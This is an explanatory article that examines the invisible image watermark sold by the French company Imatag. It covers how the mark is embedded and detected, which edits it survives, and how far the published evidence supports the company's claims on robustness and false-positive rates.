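# Imatag's invisible image watermark: how it works and how far its robustness claims are supported

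## What Imatag sells and what it claims

An invisible watermark is a small change to an image's pixels that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Imatag, a company in Rennes, France, sells such watermarks to news agencies, photo libraries and brands, which use them to recognise their pictures after others have copied, cropped or reposted them. Researchers from Inria, the French research institute for computer science, founded the company in 2015, according to a press release by IMATAG (2026). The company was previously called Lamark, and under that name it described itself in a notice on the website of CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade association, as the inventor of an "indelible and invisible link" between an image's pixels and its metadata. Mathieu Desoubeaux, the co-founder and chief executive, told the trade site Kaptur that he started as an engineer at Inria and then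 did a doctorate on video watermarking at the telecoms group Orange.

Metadata is text stored in an image file alongside the pixels, such as the photographer's name, the licence and the caption. It is an easy way to credit a picture, but it mostly disappears on the web. *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit* (2018), an Imatag study published by CEPIC, found that 3% of web images had credit or copyright metadata. Imatag had an obvious interest in a low number, but IPTC, the news industry's standards organisation, sells no watermark and has since found something similar. Its monthly crawl, *Metawatch* (2026), examined 7,350 photographs on 477 publishers' sites in November 2026. Only 9.9% still had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54% had a provenance record in the format of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A watermark in the pixels remains when software strips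 the metadata, provided that it survives any changes the software makes to the pixels.

Tracking published photographs is the company's oldest business. IMATAG (2022) announced that the news agency AFP had adopted the mark for all the photos it distributes, and that Imatag searches AFP's clients' websites and newspapers for those photos. In May 2026, dpa Picture Alliance, which distributes more than 300 million photos, videos, graphics and illustrations, announced a phased rollout across its own channels (*Germany’s leading picture agency adopts IMATAG to track image usage*, 2026). AFP has also tried the mark as proof of origin. In a test during the 2024 US elections, the watermark linked each edited news photo to the original on a secure server, and anyone with a browser plugin for fact-checkers could follow the link (AFP, 2025).

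Leak tracing requires a different mark in each copy, because the customer wants to know which copy got out. GRC Outlook's *IMATAG*, a business magazine's profile, gives the example of a manufacturer that sends a picture of an unreleased product to five partners. If the picture turns up on a gossip site, the mark shows which partner received that copy. Toulas (2020), in *Invisible ‘Imatag’ Image Watermarks to Change the Tech Leak Landscape*, reported on this use for smartphones and other gadgets. The newest use is labelling AI-generated images, and Imatag put a public demonstration of it online in November 2023.

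### Embedder, detector and key

A watermarking system consists of an embedder and a detector. The embedder adds a faint pattern to an image, and the pattern depends on a secret key. The detector measures how strongly the pattern for a given key is present in any image and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. It is called blind because it does not need the original image for comparison. According to GRC Outlook, Imatag's embedder shifts pixel values slightly according to a unique key and a perceptual mask, which maps where the human eye tolerates larger changes.

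A zero-bit watermark, the simplest kind, can only be present or absent. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a number identifying a customer. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains the name "zero-bit" by counting the detector's possible answers. A message of N bits allows 2^N + 1 answers, one for each possible message and one for "no mark here", so two answers remain when N is zero. At 48 bits there are about 281 trillion possible messages, enough to give a different number to every copy of every picture an agency sends out.

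Leak tracing has to tell recipients apart, so a single yes-or-no mark is not enough. A vendor can embed the recipient's number in a multi-bit message, or give each recipient a separate zero-bit key and try all the keys on the leaked picture. GRC Outlook writes in its profile of Imatag that the "corresponding key" delivers the recipient's details, which would fit either design. Neither the profile nor Imatag's press releases give a message length.

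That length matters because invisibility, robustness and message size trade off against each other. Robustness here means surviving ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. A stronger pattern is easier to detect after heavy JPEG compression but also easier to see. A longer message spreads the same small amount of pixel change across more bits, so each bit is weaker and an edit flips it more easily. The survey accordingly rates zero-bit marks as generally more robust and multi-bit marks as useful for more purposes. Vendors make this trade-off very differently. In C2PA's public register of watermarks, one company lists messages of 44 or 88 bits and another lists 256.

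Engineers measure the "invisible" part with PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. One takes the difference between each original pixel value and its watermarked counterpart, squares the differences and averages them to get the mean squared error (MSE). For ordinary images, whose values run from 0 to 255, the definition is then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change to the image. The typical change per pixel value is 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). At 45 dB, that is about 1.4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and each additional 6 dB halves it.

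Imatag's production watermark has an average PSNR of 45.0 dB, according to a company technical blog post (IMATAG, 2024). Among research systems, *TrustMark* (Agarwal, Bui and Collomosse, 2025) reports more than 43 dB for Adobe's watermark, a typical change of at most 1.8 pixel levels, and *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 51 dB for Microsoft's, or 0.7 levels. Imatag's figure is respectable but unexceptional, though each team measured on its own images. PSNR also averages over the whole picture, regardless of where the changes fall. Noise of two levels that is invisible in gravel may be visible in a clear sky, so a perceptual mask can make one 45 dB watermark look better than another. Imatag's engineers described one of their experimental marks as "almost invisible" at 46.8 dB and "slightly visible" at 41.9 dB, a difference of less than one pixel level.

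### The claims and their dates

Most descriptions of what the mark survives come from sales material, and the list of edits varies from one text to the next. The longest list is in *Secure and Monitor Your Visual Content* (2018), a set of slides that IMATAG prepared for a picture-industry event. Undated product listings in two software directories, TrustRadius and Slashdot (*Imatag Description*), contain further claims.

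| Date | Where | Edits the mark is said to survive | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, as Lamark | CEPIC | cropping, resizing, compression, colour changes | "indelible" |
| 2018 | IMATAG | compression, resizing, cropping, flipping, colour changes, format changes, screen capture | "no possible confusion" |
| Undated | GRC Outlook | cropping, resizing, strong compression, screenshots | works on "even an extract" |
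| Undated | TrustRadius | compression, cropping, scaling, screenshots | "cannot be reverse engineered" |
| Undated | Slashdot | resizing, cropping, trimming, posting on social networks, screenshots | |
| May 2026 | dpa Picture Alliance | resizing, cropping, format conversion, re-encoding | "forensic-grade evidence" |
| July 2026 | IMATAG | cropping, resizing, compression, re-encoding, screenshots | "indelible", "verified matches" |

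Cropping and resizing are on every list. Screenshots are missing from the German agency's announcement but reappear in the company's own text two months later, so the omission probably reflects what a picture agency cares about. Flipping is on the 2018 slides, and the trade journalist Pickerell (2018), in *Imatag*, also wrote that customers could "reverse" a picture without losing the mark, but neither of the 2026 announcements mentions it. Rotation is on none of the lists. An edit's absence from a short list in a press release is weak evidence that the mark can't survive it, but the claim that the mark survives flipping dates from 2018.

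The larger gap is that no statement in the table specifies how severe an edit the mark withstands. "Cropping" can mean removing a thin border or nine tenths of the picture, and JPEG compression can be imperceptible or ruin the image. Customers could at least test this themselves, since PetaPixel's *Imatag Uses Invisible Watermarks to Protect Your Photos* (2017) described a web demonstration that accepted a visitor's own image. A photographer who tested the service for Fstoppers' *Auto-Detect Copyright Infringements* found the mark "quite robust" but added that there is a limit to what an image can undergo.

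The claim "cannot be reverse engineered" concerns security, meaning resistance to a person who is trying to remove, copy or forge the mark, whereas the lists of edits concern accidental changes from ordinary handling. "Tamper-proof" is also a security claim, both in AFP's account of the election test and in *Imatag*, a listing by the software partner Orange Logic. A mark can survive every edit in the table and still be defeated by someone who knows how the detector works.

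Imatag makes strong claims about false positives (unmarked images that the detector reports as marked), but none of the statements in the table gives a false-positive rate for the product. The 2018 slides promise certified usages with "no possible confusion". The 2022 release says that AFP had been looking for "error-free identification" and could now save the time it had spent weeding out false positives. The July 2026 release contrasts "verified matches" with "probabilistic look-alikes". That contrast is partly fair, because visual search finds pictures that resemble each other and cannot separate two nearly identical frames from one photo shoot that went to different clients, while two different watermarks can. But a watermark detector is also probabilistic. Imatag's engineers say so in the 2024 post, where they decide whether an image is marked by calculating how often an unmarked one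 would score as high.

The company has also called its technology patented ever since it was named Lamark, including in IMATAG (2025) and in July 2026. None of these texts gives a patent number, so the claim does not help outsiders learn how the present product works.

### Lamark, BZH, the demonstration and the research prototypes

The claims are hard to test because the most detailed public evidence is about systems other than the one customers buy. The 2024 post discusses several systems with names that are easy to mix up.

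The production watermark is called lamark, after the company's old name. Imatag applies it to finished images, whether a camera or an AI model made them. As far as public records show, it is the current product. C2PA's register has listed "com.imatag.lamark.v1", for still images only, since 26 February 2025. The register exists because C2PA's provenance records are easily lost. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* explains that the C2PA specification lets a watermark lead back to the content even when the file's underlying bits differ, and requires the watermark to come from an approved list. Imatag's entry has a one-line description, a contact address and a link, but no message length or test results. Outsiders therefore know only lamark's average PSNR, its performance in Imatag's own benchmark, and the outline in the slides, with the key and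 the perceptual mask. The slides are six years older than the benchmark, and no public source shows whether Imatag was selling the same algorithm in both years.

BZH, short for Blind Zero-bit Hiding, is a neural watermarking system that Imatag built and described in the 2024 post. Its engineers started from HiDDeN, an earlier research system in which neural networks learn to hide and read a message, and removed the message, so BZH detects only whether a watermark is present. They published the detection formula, the statistical correction it needs and results at three strengths, but kept the full detector private. BZH gives the best available view of how Imatag's engineers think about detection, but the post compares it with lamark as a separate system.

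The public demonstration combines BZH with Stable Signature, a method that changes an image generator so that every picture comes out already marked. Imatag released it two days after Stability AI published the generator SDXL Turbo in November 2023. The method changes the decoder, the last stage of the generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels. Imatag offers four versions of that decoder, from "weak" to "extreme", on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with one small detector. Its engineers trained this detector to recognise only the demonstration's mark, as a stand-in they could publish without giving away the BZH detector. The demonstration is the most open of all these systems to outside testing, and Imatag promises the least about it, stating in its post that it is not secure.

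The claims about flipping are easy to misread because they concern two different watermarks. The commercial mark survives a flip, according to the 2018 slides, but the demonstration's mark does not, according to the 2024 post. Both claims can be true, and neither is evidence for or against the other.

Stable Signature is a research prototype, not an Imatag product. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues developed it at Meta AI and Inria's centre in Rennes and described it in *The Stable Signature* (2023). Their version hides a multi-bit signature that a separate network reads back, which can identify the source of an image as well as flag it as generated. Imatag replaced that reader with BZH and retrained the decoder to match, so measurements of the original method apply only partly to the demonstration. They apply to lamark only where the two designs behave alike, and Imatag has not published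 enough about lamark for an outsider to know where that is.

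## How the mark is embedded and which edits it survives

Imatag has not published how lamark, its production watermark, changes an image. Public sources describe three other embedding methods that its engineers developed or adapted. Each uses a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and embedding moves those numbers towards a secret target. In the oldest method, a program adjusts each picture's pixels step by step. Another, BZH, descends from a system in which a second network learns to add the mark in one pass. In the third, used in the public demonstration, the image generator produces the mark along with the picture.

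### A secret direction in a classification network

Older watermarks usually hide their signal in an image's frequency components, and the detector then has to line up with the embedded pattern almost exactly. To make detection more tolerant of edits, Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon (2020), in *Are Classification Deep Neural Networks Good for Blind Image Watermarking?*, explored hiding the signal in the internal numbers of a network trained to recognise objects. Such a network has to produce similar outputs for a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, so its internal numbers should change little under such edits. The three had presented the idea at a conference as *Are Deep Neural Networks good for blind image watermarking?* (2018). Vukotić and Chappelier worked for Imatag under its old name, Lamark, and Furon for Inria.

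Embedding works as follows:

1. Feed the image to VGG19, a standard classification network, and take the output of one internal layer. In the main tests this was 4,096 numbers, which form a vector x after a statistical correction.
2. Draw a random direction a in the same 4,096-dimensional space. This is the key. The detector reports a mark if x lies within a fixed angle θ of the line through a, so the region that counts as marked is a pair of cones.
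3. Calculate how deep inside the cones the image lies, with R(x) = (x·a)² / cos²θ − ‖x‖². R is negative outside and positive inside. A positive value is roughly the power of the random noise needed to push x out again.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects R, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat.
5. Stop when the PSNR has fallen to 42 dB, a typical change of two levels per pixel value.

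Embedding changes only the picture and leaves the network fixed. Attackers use the same procedure to make adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. A perceptual mask reduces the change in flat areas such as skin and walls, with almost no loss of robustness. Embedding takes about 20 times as long as detection.

How well the mark survives rotation depends heavily on which layer of the network is used. Vukotić and colleagues measured the mark's strength by its p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score at least as high. In the network's first pooling layer, close to the pixels, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁴, but a 5° rotation raised it to about 0.2, which is no evidence of a mark. In the deeper layer they chose, the same rotation raised it only from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

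They tested the method on 117 professional photographs, typically 2048 by 1350 pixels, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. The detection rate for a conventional wavelet watermark at the same PSNR fell to about 25% after a rotation of half a degree and to zero after one degree, while the rate for the new mark declined gradually. When cropping left 90% of the picture, the detector found only half of the new marks. The wavelet mark survived JPEG compression better than the new one, probably because it was spread over about a million numbers instead of 4,096. To their surprise, the new mark also survived horizontal flips, which they attributed to mirrored scenes in the training photographs.

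Retraining the network on rotated, stretched and rescaled pictures made the mark more robust to rotation. Combining features from overlapping regions of the image made it more robust to both rotation and crops. Vukotić and colleagues still concluded that the method suited mild geometric edits, and that stronger ones would require realigning the picture first. In the paper's review record, they also told a peer reviewer that it was a study and did not propose a new watermarking technique, which is a reason not to treat its numbers as lamark's.

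In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on 118 photographs from the same collection, with the same false-positive rate and a PSNR of at least 42 dB. Furon was again a co-author. They compared the 2020 method with their own, which uses a network trained without labels and simulates edits while it embeds the mark. The table shows the share of marked images detected.

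| Edit | 2020 method, best published result | 2020 method, re-implemented | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 25° | about 30% | 27% | 100% |
| Crop to 50% of the area | about 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Crop to 10% of the area | about 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Resize to 70% | | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | | 25% | 100% |
| JPEG quality 50 | about 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Simulated phone screenshot | | 86% | 97% |

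The two versions of the 2020 method differ by 90 percentage points on the 50% crop, so implementation details can matter as much as the basic idea. In the 2021 experiments, recovering a message was also much harder than detecting a mark. At 40 dB and JPEG quality 50, on a more varied set of photographs, the zero-bit detector found 81% of marks with a false-positive rate of one in a million. When the same method carried 30 bits, 98.9% of the messages were decoded with at least one wrong bit. Error-correcting codes can repair some of these errors, but results for a zero-bit mark don't apply to a product that has to recover a customer number.

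### HiDDeN and BZH

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, replaced the slow adjustment of each picture with a trained embedder. Their encoder network receives a picture and a message, copies the message to every pixel position and outputs a marked picture. A noise layer then damages the picture by cropping, blurring or compressing it, and a decoder network tries to read the message from what remains. A further network, the adversary, guesses whether a picture carries a message. The encoder and decoder learn together by minimising

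L = L_M + λ_I · L_I + λ_G · L_G.

L_M measures errors in the message, L_I measures the change to the pixels, and L_G measures how easily the adversary detects the mark. The weights λ_I and λ_G set the balance between robustness and visibility.

JPEG was an obstacle because this kind of training needs each step to respond smoothly to small changes, and JPEG rounds its numbers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on an imitation that deletes the fine detail JPEG would mostly discard. With 30-bit messages in 128-pixel pictures, a network trained without damage read 50% of the bits correctly after real JPEG compression, which is no better than guessing. Training on the imitation raised this to 85%, but it also made the mark much stronger, lowering PSNR in the brightness channel from 44.6 to 30.1 dB. A learned watermark is robust mostly to the edits its designers simulate, and making it robust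 also makes it more visible.

BZH keeps this joint training, but its detector outputs a long vector and compares it with one generated from the key. IMATAG says it retrained the system on crops, resizing, JPEG and "recapture attacks", and that it strictly controls the size of the pixel change. It does not say how strong the simulated edits were or what recapture included.

### Marking inside the image generator

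For Stable Signature, the basis of the demonstration, Fernandez and colleagues first trained a HiDDeN embedder and detector, then threw the embedder away. They next fine-tuned the generator's decoder. In each training step, the original decoder and the modified one both rebuild the same picture from the generator's internal representation, and the detector reads the modified version. The loss is

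L = L_m + λ_i · L_i,

where L_m is the error in the detected signature and L_i is the perceptual difference between the two pictures. This took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. The resulting change is large, with a PSNR of around 30 dB, but nobody outside has the unmarked picture to compare it with, and the decoder learned to put the signal in textured areas.

Imatag changed both parts of the loss for its demonstration. L_m became −v·v′, where v is the vector expected for the key and v′ is the one detected, both scaled to length one, so the loss is lowest when they point the same way. For L_i, Imatag returned to the loss originally used to train the decoder, which rewards a plausible reconstruction and penalises pictures that an adversary network can tell from real ones. Its engineers reasoned that the marked picture only has to look right, since nobody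 is supposed to have the unmarked decoder. They varied the weight on L_m to produce the four strengths from "weak" to "extreme".

In Meta and Inria's version, the detector read 99% of the 48 bits correctly from untouched pictures, 95% after a crop to a tenth of the area, 91% after resizing to 70%, and 88% at JPEG quality 50. Cropping does less harm than resizing because the decoder repeats small patches of the pattern across the whole image. A crop removes many of the patches but leaves the rest at their original size, whereas resizing changes the size of every one. Fernandez and colleagues showed this by training a smaller detector without simulated edits. It read all the bits after the crop but only 48% after resizing. Adding simulated edits to the training raised the figure for resizing to 91%.

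Imatag handled resizing by scaling every picture to a fixed size of 256 pixels before detection, so a shrunken copy reaches the detector at the usual scale. However, the decoder needs retraining for each output size. Rescaling probably also makes the mark harder to detect in crops, because a cropped picture needs less shrinking than a whole one, so its pattern is enlarged when it reaches the detector.

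### Imatag's benchmark of January 2024

The only published comparison that includes lamark is Imatag's own. Its engineers generated about 5,000 pictures with SDXL Turbo, using captions from a standard photo collection as prompts. They compared the demonstration's four decoders with five marks added to finished pictures: lamark at an average PSNR of 45.0 dB, BZH at three strengths (46.8, 43.8 and 41.9 dB), and DCTDWT at 42.6 dB. DCTDWT, the default in Stable Diffusion's original code, is an open-source mark that hides 48 bits in frequency components. Imatag published curves of detection against false positives and a written summary, but no table of rates.

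The detector found lamark in every unedited picture. DCTDWT and the "weak" decoder did worst. The "extreme" decoder, whose mark was very visible, only matched the faintest BZH setting, which suggests that adding a mark after the image is made works better for the same amount of visible change.

For the milder test, the engineers brightened the images by a factor of 1.5, cropped them to the central 50% and saved them as JPEGs at quality 80. DCTDWT did worse than random guessing. The faintest BZH setting fell to the level of the "weak" decoder, so BZH's performance dropped more than that of the generator's marks. Lamark still performed best by a large margin.

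The harder test also halved the image size and lowered the JPEG quality to 50. Lamark lost its lead and only matched the middle BZH setting, which changes pixel values by about 15% more on average. Only the strongest BZH setting, which is slightly visible at 41.9 dB, kept what IMATAG called "a decent level of performance". The company's own evidence therefore shows that lamark at 45 dB does not reliably survive this combination of ordinary edits.

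That combination leaves only about an eighth of the original pixels, even before heavy compression, if the reduction halves each side and the crop removes half the area. Generated pictures are also small compared with a news agency's originals, and Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues got better results on high-resolution photographs, which have more pixels to carry the mark. Lamark may therefore do better on a large press photo than it did here. It is hard to tell which edit caused the trouble, because the size and the JPEG quality changed together and Imatag reported no results for single edits.

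### The claims, edit by edit

The claims that the mark survives compression and colour changes have reasonable support. In the milder test, Lamark performed well under JPEG compression at quality 80 and strong brightening. Brightening is not a demanding test for a modern watermark, though, since all the systems compared in *Pixel Seal* (2025) did well against simple changes of that kind. The benchmark did not cover changes of hue or contrast, or conversion to formats other than JPEG.

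There is evidence that the mark survives cropping to about half the picture, at least when the middle remains. The evidence for smaller pieces is older and informal. In December 2017 PetaPixel tried different crops in Imatag's web demonstration, which identified surprisingly small pieces if they contained detail but failed on pieces of the same size from a dark, plain background. This would be expected of a mark that avoids flat areas to stay invisible. The claim that the mark survives in "even an extract" is therefore true of only some extracts, depending on the photograph and the size of the piece. PetaPixel gave no dimensions or success rates, and the algorithm may have changed since.

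How well the mark survives resizing is harder to judge. Lamark's only published result after resizing comes from the harder test, which also used heavier compression. It performed poorly there, but the compression may have caused that.

There are no published measurements to support the claim in Imatag's sales texts that lamark survives screenshots. A screenshot copies the pixels that a device sends to its display, though the viewing program may have rescaled the picture and the copy may include menus and captions. A photograph of a screen is harder to survive because it adds perspective distortion, colour shifts, sensor noise and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when the camera's pixel grid overlaps the screen's. *TIACam* (2026) simulates these effects to train a watermark for recaptured images. According to *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), surviving a camera typically requires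 a stronger mark, which degrades the picture. This matters for leak tracing because an employee who suspects that a picture is marked can photograph the monitor.

BZH's training on recapture shows that Imatag's engineers considered the problem, but the benchmark did not test screenshots or recapture, so it does not measure how well the training worked. The closest available figure is the 86% in the table above for the re-implemented 2020 method. That test simulated a screenshot by pasting the picture into a template of a social media feed, according to Facebook AI's *Get Started*, the guide to the software used. It did not involve a camera or test lamark.

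Imatag claims that its commercial watermark survives flipping, but does not claim this for the one in the demonstration. It notes that in the demonstration, one could run the detector again on the mirrored image. This would work for any watermark, so the claim about the commercial one is plausible, but Imatag has published no test of it.

The demonstration also fails on rotations, which the benchmark left out. Training can make learned marks more robust to rotation. When Fernandez and colleagues simulated 90° turns during training, the share of bits their small detector read correctly rose from 56% to 99%. A buyer whose pictures get straightened or tilted should ask for results at specific angles.

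The 2018 review in Fstoppers provides limited evidence of robustness because it mainly tested Imatag's web search. That search also looks for visually similar pictures, so the results do not show how many marks survived. The reviewer published marked photographs on a blog on 23 January and received the first notification six weeks later, on 6 March. Imatag's dashboard then listed 39 results, one of them "certified", from about 107 million crawled images. The service also found pictures that had gone from Instagram to Tumblr automatically.

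No newer independent test of lamark appears to be public as of December 2026, and outside tests of some competitors give reason to want one. According to NeuronFeed's *Meta's Stable Signature watermark fails accuracy tests*, the security researcher Neal Krawetz found that Meta's version of Stable Signature, Google's SynthID and Adobe's TrustMark all fell short of their claimed accuracy. SynthID's true detection rate was about 95%, against a claimed 99.97%. Imatag's own demonstration has also become harder to check, because the interactive version on its Hugging Face page showed a runtime error in June 2026. The decoders and the small detector were still listed there for anyone willing to write their own test.

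## How detection works and how false positives are controlled

Edits weaken a watermark, so a detector has to recognize a mark when only part of its signal survives. If it is too lenient, it will also report marks in pictures that never had one. Watermark designers treat detection as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the image is unmarked. The detector computes a score and then its p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score at least as high. It reports a mark only if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance.

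If the p-values are correct, the limit set on them is also the false-positive rate. With a limit of one in a million (10⁻⁶), one unmarked image in a million is wrongly detected as marked, on average. IMATAG drew two limits on its 2024 benchmark curves: 10⁻³, which is common in research, and 10⁻¹², which it described as "almost no errors per test". In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026), Gesny and Giboulot chose 10⁻⁶ and argued that guaranteeing this modest rate under every kind of attack is worth far more than guaranteeing 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under a few edits.

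### From correlation to p-value

Imatag has published the calculation for BZH but not for lamark. BZH's detector works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the image into a vector of d numbers. After a statistical correction, the detector scales this vector to length one.
2. The key determines a second vector of length one, which points in a random direction.
3. The detector multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result is the correlation c, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
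4. It converts c into a p-value with the formula

P(C > c) = I_{1−c²}((d−1)/2, 1/2).

Here C is the correlation that an unmarked image would give, and I is the regularized incomplete beta function. Its value I_x(a, b) is the area under the curve s^(a−1) · (1−s)^(b−1) from s = 0 to x, divided by the area from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the geometry of a sphere. Vectors of length one end on the surface of a sphere of radius one, and those whose correlation with the key exceeds c form a cap centred on the key. If the vectors of unmarked images are spread evenly over the surface, the chance that one falls in the cap is the cap's share of the surface area. In three dimensions, the cap has an area of 2π(1−c) and the sphere 4π, so the share is (1−c)/2.

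In d dimensions, a thin band of the surface at height t, measured along the key's direction, has an area proportional to (1−t²)^((d−3)/2). The cap's share of the surface is the total area of the bands from c to 1 divided by the total from −1 to 1. Substituting s = 1−t² turns this into ½ · I_{1−c²}((d−1)/2, 1/2), which is half the value given by Imatag's formula.

A small case, with d = 3 and c = 0.9, confirms the factor of two. The published formula gives 1 − √0.81, or 10%, while the cap around the key covers only (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5%, of the sphere. The formula also counts the cap on the opposite side. IMATAG defines the p-value using only correlations higher than the observed one, so a detector that follows this definition has half the stated false-positive rate. Overstating the rate is the safer error, and a factor of two hardly matters at 10⁻¹².

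With many dimensions, even a fairly low correlation is unlikely to arise by chance. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.30 still leaves the vectors 73° apart, but by the formula, the probability of a chance correlation at least that strong is about one in a million. The 10⁻³ limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 and the 10⁻¹² limit to about 0.43, so roughly doubling the required correlation makes a detector a billion times stricter. These figures are only illustrations, because Imatag has not published the number of dimensions that BZH uses.

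### The cones of Broken Arrows

The second cap was useful in an older zero-bit watermark, which Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas built for BOWS-2, an international contest to break a watermarking system. *Broken Arrows* (2008) describes its detector, which accepts vectors inside a double cone, as does the 2020 method of Furon and Imatag's engineers. A double cone cuts the sphere in two opposite caps. Accepting both helps the embedder, which can push each picture towards the nearer one.

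Broken Arrows uses several of these cones. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) describes the contest version. From a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the software extracted 258,048 wavelet coefficients, which describe the picture's detail at different scales. It used a secret set of patterns to reduce them to 256 numbers, and in that smaller space the key defined 30 double cones with axes at right angles to one another. The embedder chose the cone closest to the picture's vector and moved the vector inside, as far from the border as the permitted change allowed. The detector measured the vector's correlation with all 30 axes, ignored the signs and compared the largest value with the threshold.

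Adding cones shortens the push needed to reach one, but it also makes an unmarked image more likely to land in one by accident. If each double cone has a false-positive rate of P, N cones have a combined rate of at most N · P. The contest system used 30 cones and had an overall rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so each cone could contribute about 10⁻⁷.

In *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique* (2009), Furon, Jégourel and colleagues gave an exact formula, mathematically identical to BZH's, for the false-alarm probability of a single double cone. They were somewhat surprised that nobody had found it before. Watermarking papers had often used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is a poor approximation for very rare events. In 256 dimensions, for example, it overstates the probability of a correlation above 0.43 about elevenfold.

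BZH also compares an angle with a threshold, so its statistics are similar, although its vector comes from a neural network instead of a wavelet transform. In both cases, the formula is correct for a given key only if the vectors of unmarked images are spread evenly in all directions.

### Whitening

Neural networks do not normally spread their outputs evenly. Vukotić and colleagues attributed this mainly to functions such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and so confines all vectors to one corner of the space. A detector whose key points towards that corner would report marks in many unmarked pictures.

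Even a moderate bias toward the key makes the calculated false positive rate far too low. Suppose that unmarked images in 256 dimensions have an average correlation of 0.20 with the key instead of zero. Roughly 5% of them would then exceed 0.30, the threshold that is supposed to let through one in a million, so the detector would produce about 50,000 times as many false positives as its p-values implied.

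Whitening is a learned correction for this. Engineers run the detector on a large set of unmarked images and calculate the average output vector and how the numbers in the vectors vary together. They subtract the average from each new vector, then stretch and mix the numbers so they all vary equally and none is correlated with another. IMATAG learned this correction from Flickr100k, a collection of about 100,000 photographs. It used ZCA whitening, which keeps the corrected numbers as close as possible to the originals.

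Its engineers then checked the result on 5,000 AI-generated images. Correct p-values for unmarked images are uniform, so 10% fall below 0.1, half below 0.5 and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between these expected shares and the observed ones, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. That probability was 4 × 10⁻³⁴ before whitening and 0.2586 afterwards, so chance would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one about a quarter of the time. These probabilities imply that the largest gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 1.4.

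This is good evidence that the correction works for typical images. It also carried over from photographs to generated images, which it had not been fitted to. But a sample of 5,000 gives almost no information about very rare events. If five of the images had wrongly received p-values below 10⁻¹², the real false-positive rate at that limit would be about one in a thousand, a billion times too high. Yet they would shift the observed shares by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little for the test to detect.

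Whitening also corrects only the average and the correlations, so the whitened distribution can still contain too many extreme values. Vukotić and colleagues acknowledged that centring and whitening do not guarantee an exactly even spread. A web crawl also contains logos, charts and scanned pages, which neither the Flickr photographs nor the generated images represent well.

BZH's rate of 10⁻¹² is therefore a prediction from the formula. The false-positive rates in Imatag's benchmark are also predictions, which its engineers calculated from each detector's p-values. They published the uniformity test for BZH but not for lamark.

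### Counting false positives

Another way to estimate the false positive rate is to run the detector on unmarked images and count its mistakes. Furon and colleagues worked out how many images this takes. Seeing even one false positive takes about 1/P images, where P is the true rate. With n images, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(P·n), so measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 100/P images. That is 100 million images for a rate of one in a million, and 100 trillion for a rate of one in a trillion.

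They concluded that nobody could check vendors' claims of false-positive rates below 10⁻⁶. In their view, efforts to standardise watermarking failed because a vendor whose watermark did badly in a robustness comparison could always reply that its false-positive rate was lower than its competitors'.

Their own method reaches the rare event in small steps. A program generates thousands of random vectors, keeps the half with the highest scores, and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of these, accepting a copy only if its score is still above the current cut-off. Each round raises the cut-off and halves the probability of exceeding it, so 34 rounds reach about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. In a test where the exact probability was 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, all 1,000 runs at the largest setting gave estimates between 3.6 and 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹. Each run needed about 430,000 detections, whereas plain counting would have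 needed more than two trillion for similar precision.

However, the program drew its vectors from a statistical model, not from real images. It can confirm the arithmetic for a complicated detection region, such as 30 overlapping cones, but the answer is accurate only if the model describes the vectors of real images. BZH's formula depends on the same assumption.

Imatag used stored scores from a large image set to estimate p-values for the small detector that it released with its public demonstration. This detector is a ResNet-18, a compact standard network. It was trained to imitate the full BZH detector on marked images but received only ordinary classification training on unmarked ones. It outputs a single score instead of the vector that the spherical formula requires, so Imatag ran it on a million Flickr images and stored the scores. The p-value of a new image is approximately the share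 of stored scores that are at least as extreme as its own.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, as long as new pictures resemble the Flickr collection. But it can't measure rates much below one in a million, because a p-value of 10⁻⁶ is based on a single stored image. If no stored score is as extreme, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at the 95% confidence level. The estimate is accurate to within about 10% only for rates of one in ten thousand or more. IMATAG fairly calls it "a crude estimate" that allows detection with "moderate confidence".

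### Krawetz's tests of other watermarks

Outside tests have found much higher false-positive rates for another company's watermark, Adobe's TrustMark. According to NeuronFeed, Neal Krawetz found a rate of 10–20%. The article contrasts this with Adobe's claim of 96% bit accuracy, but bit accuracy measures only how much of a message the detector reads correctly from marked images. A detector can do this well and still find messages in unmarked images.

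NeuronFeed gives no false-positive rate for Meta's Stable Signature, which Krawetz also tested. It also omits the number of images, the threshold and how Krawetz processed the detectors' outputs. It reports Krawetz's view that the systems share a "fundamental mistake" but does not identify the mistake.

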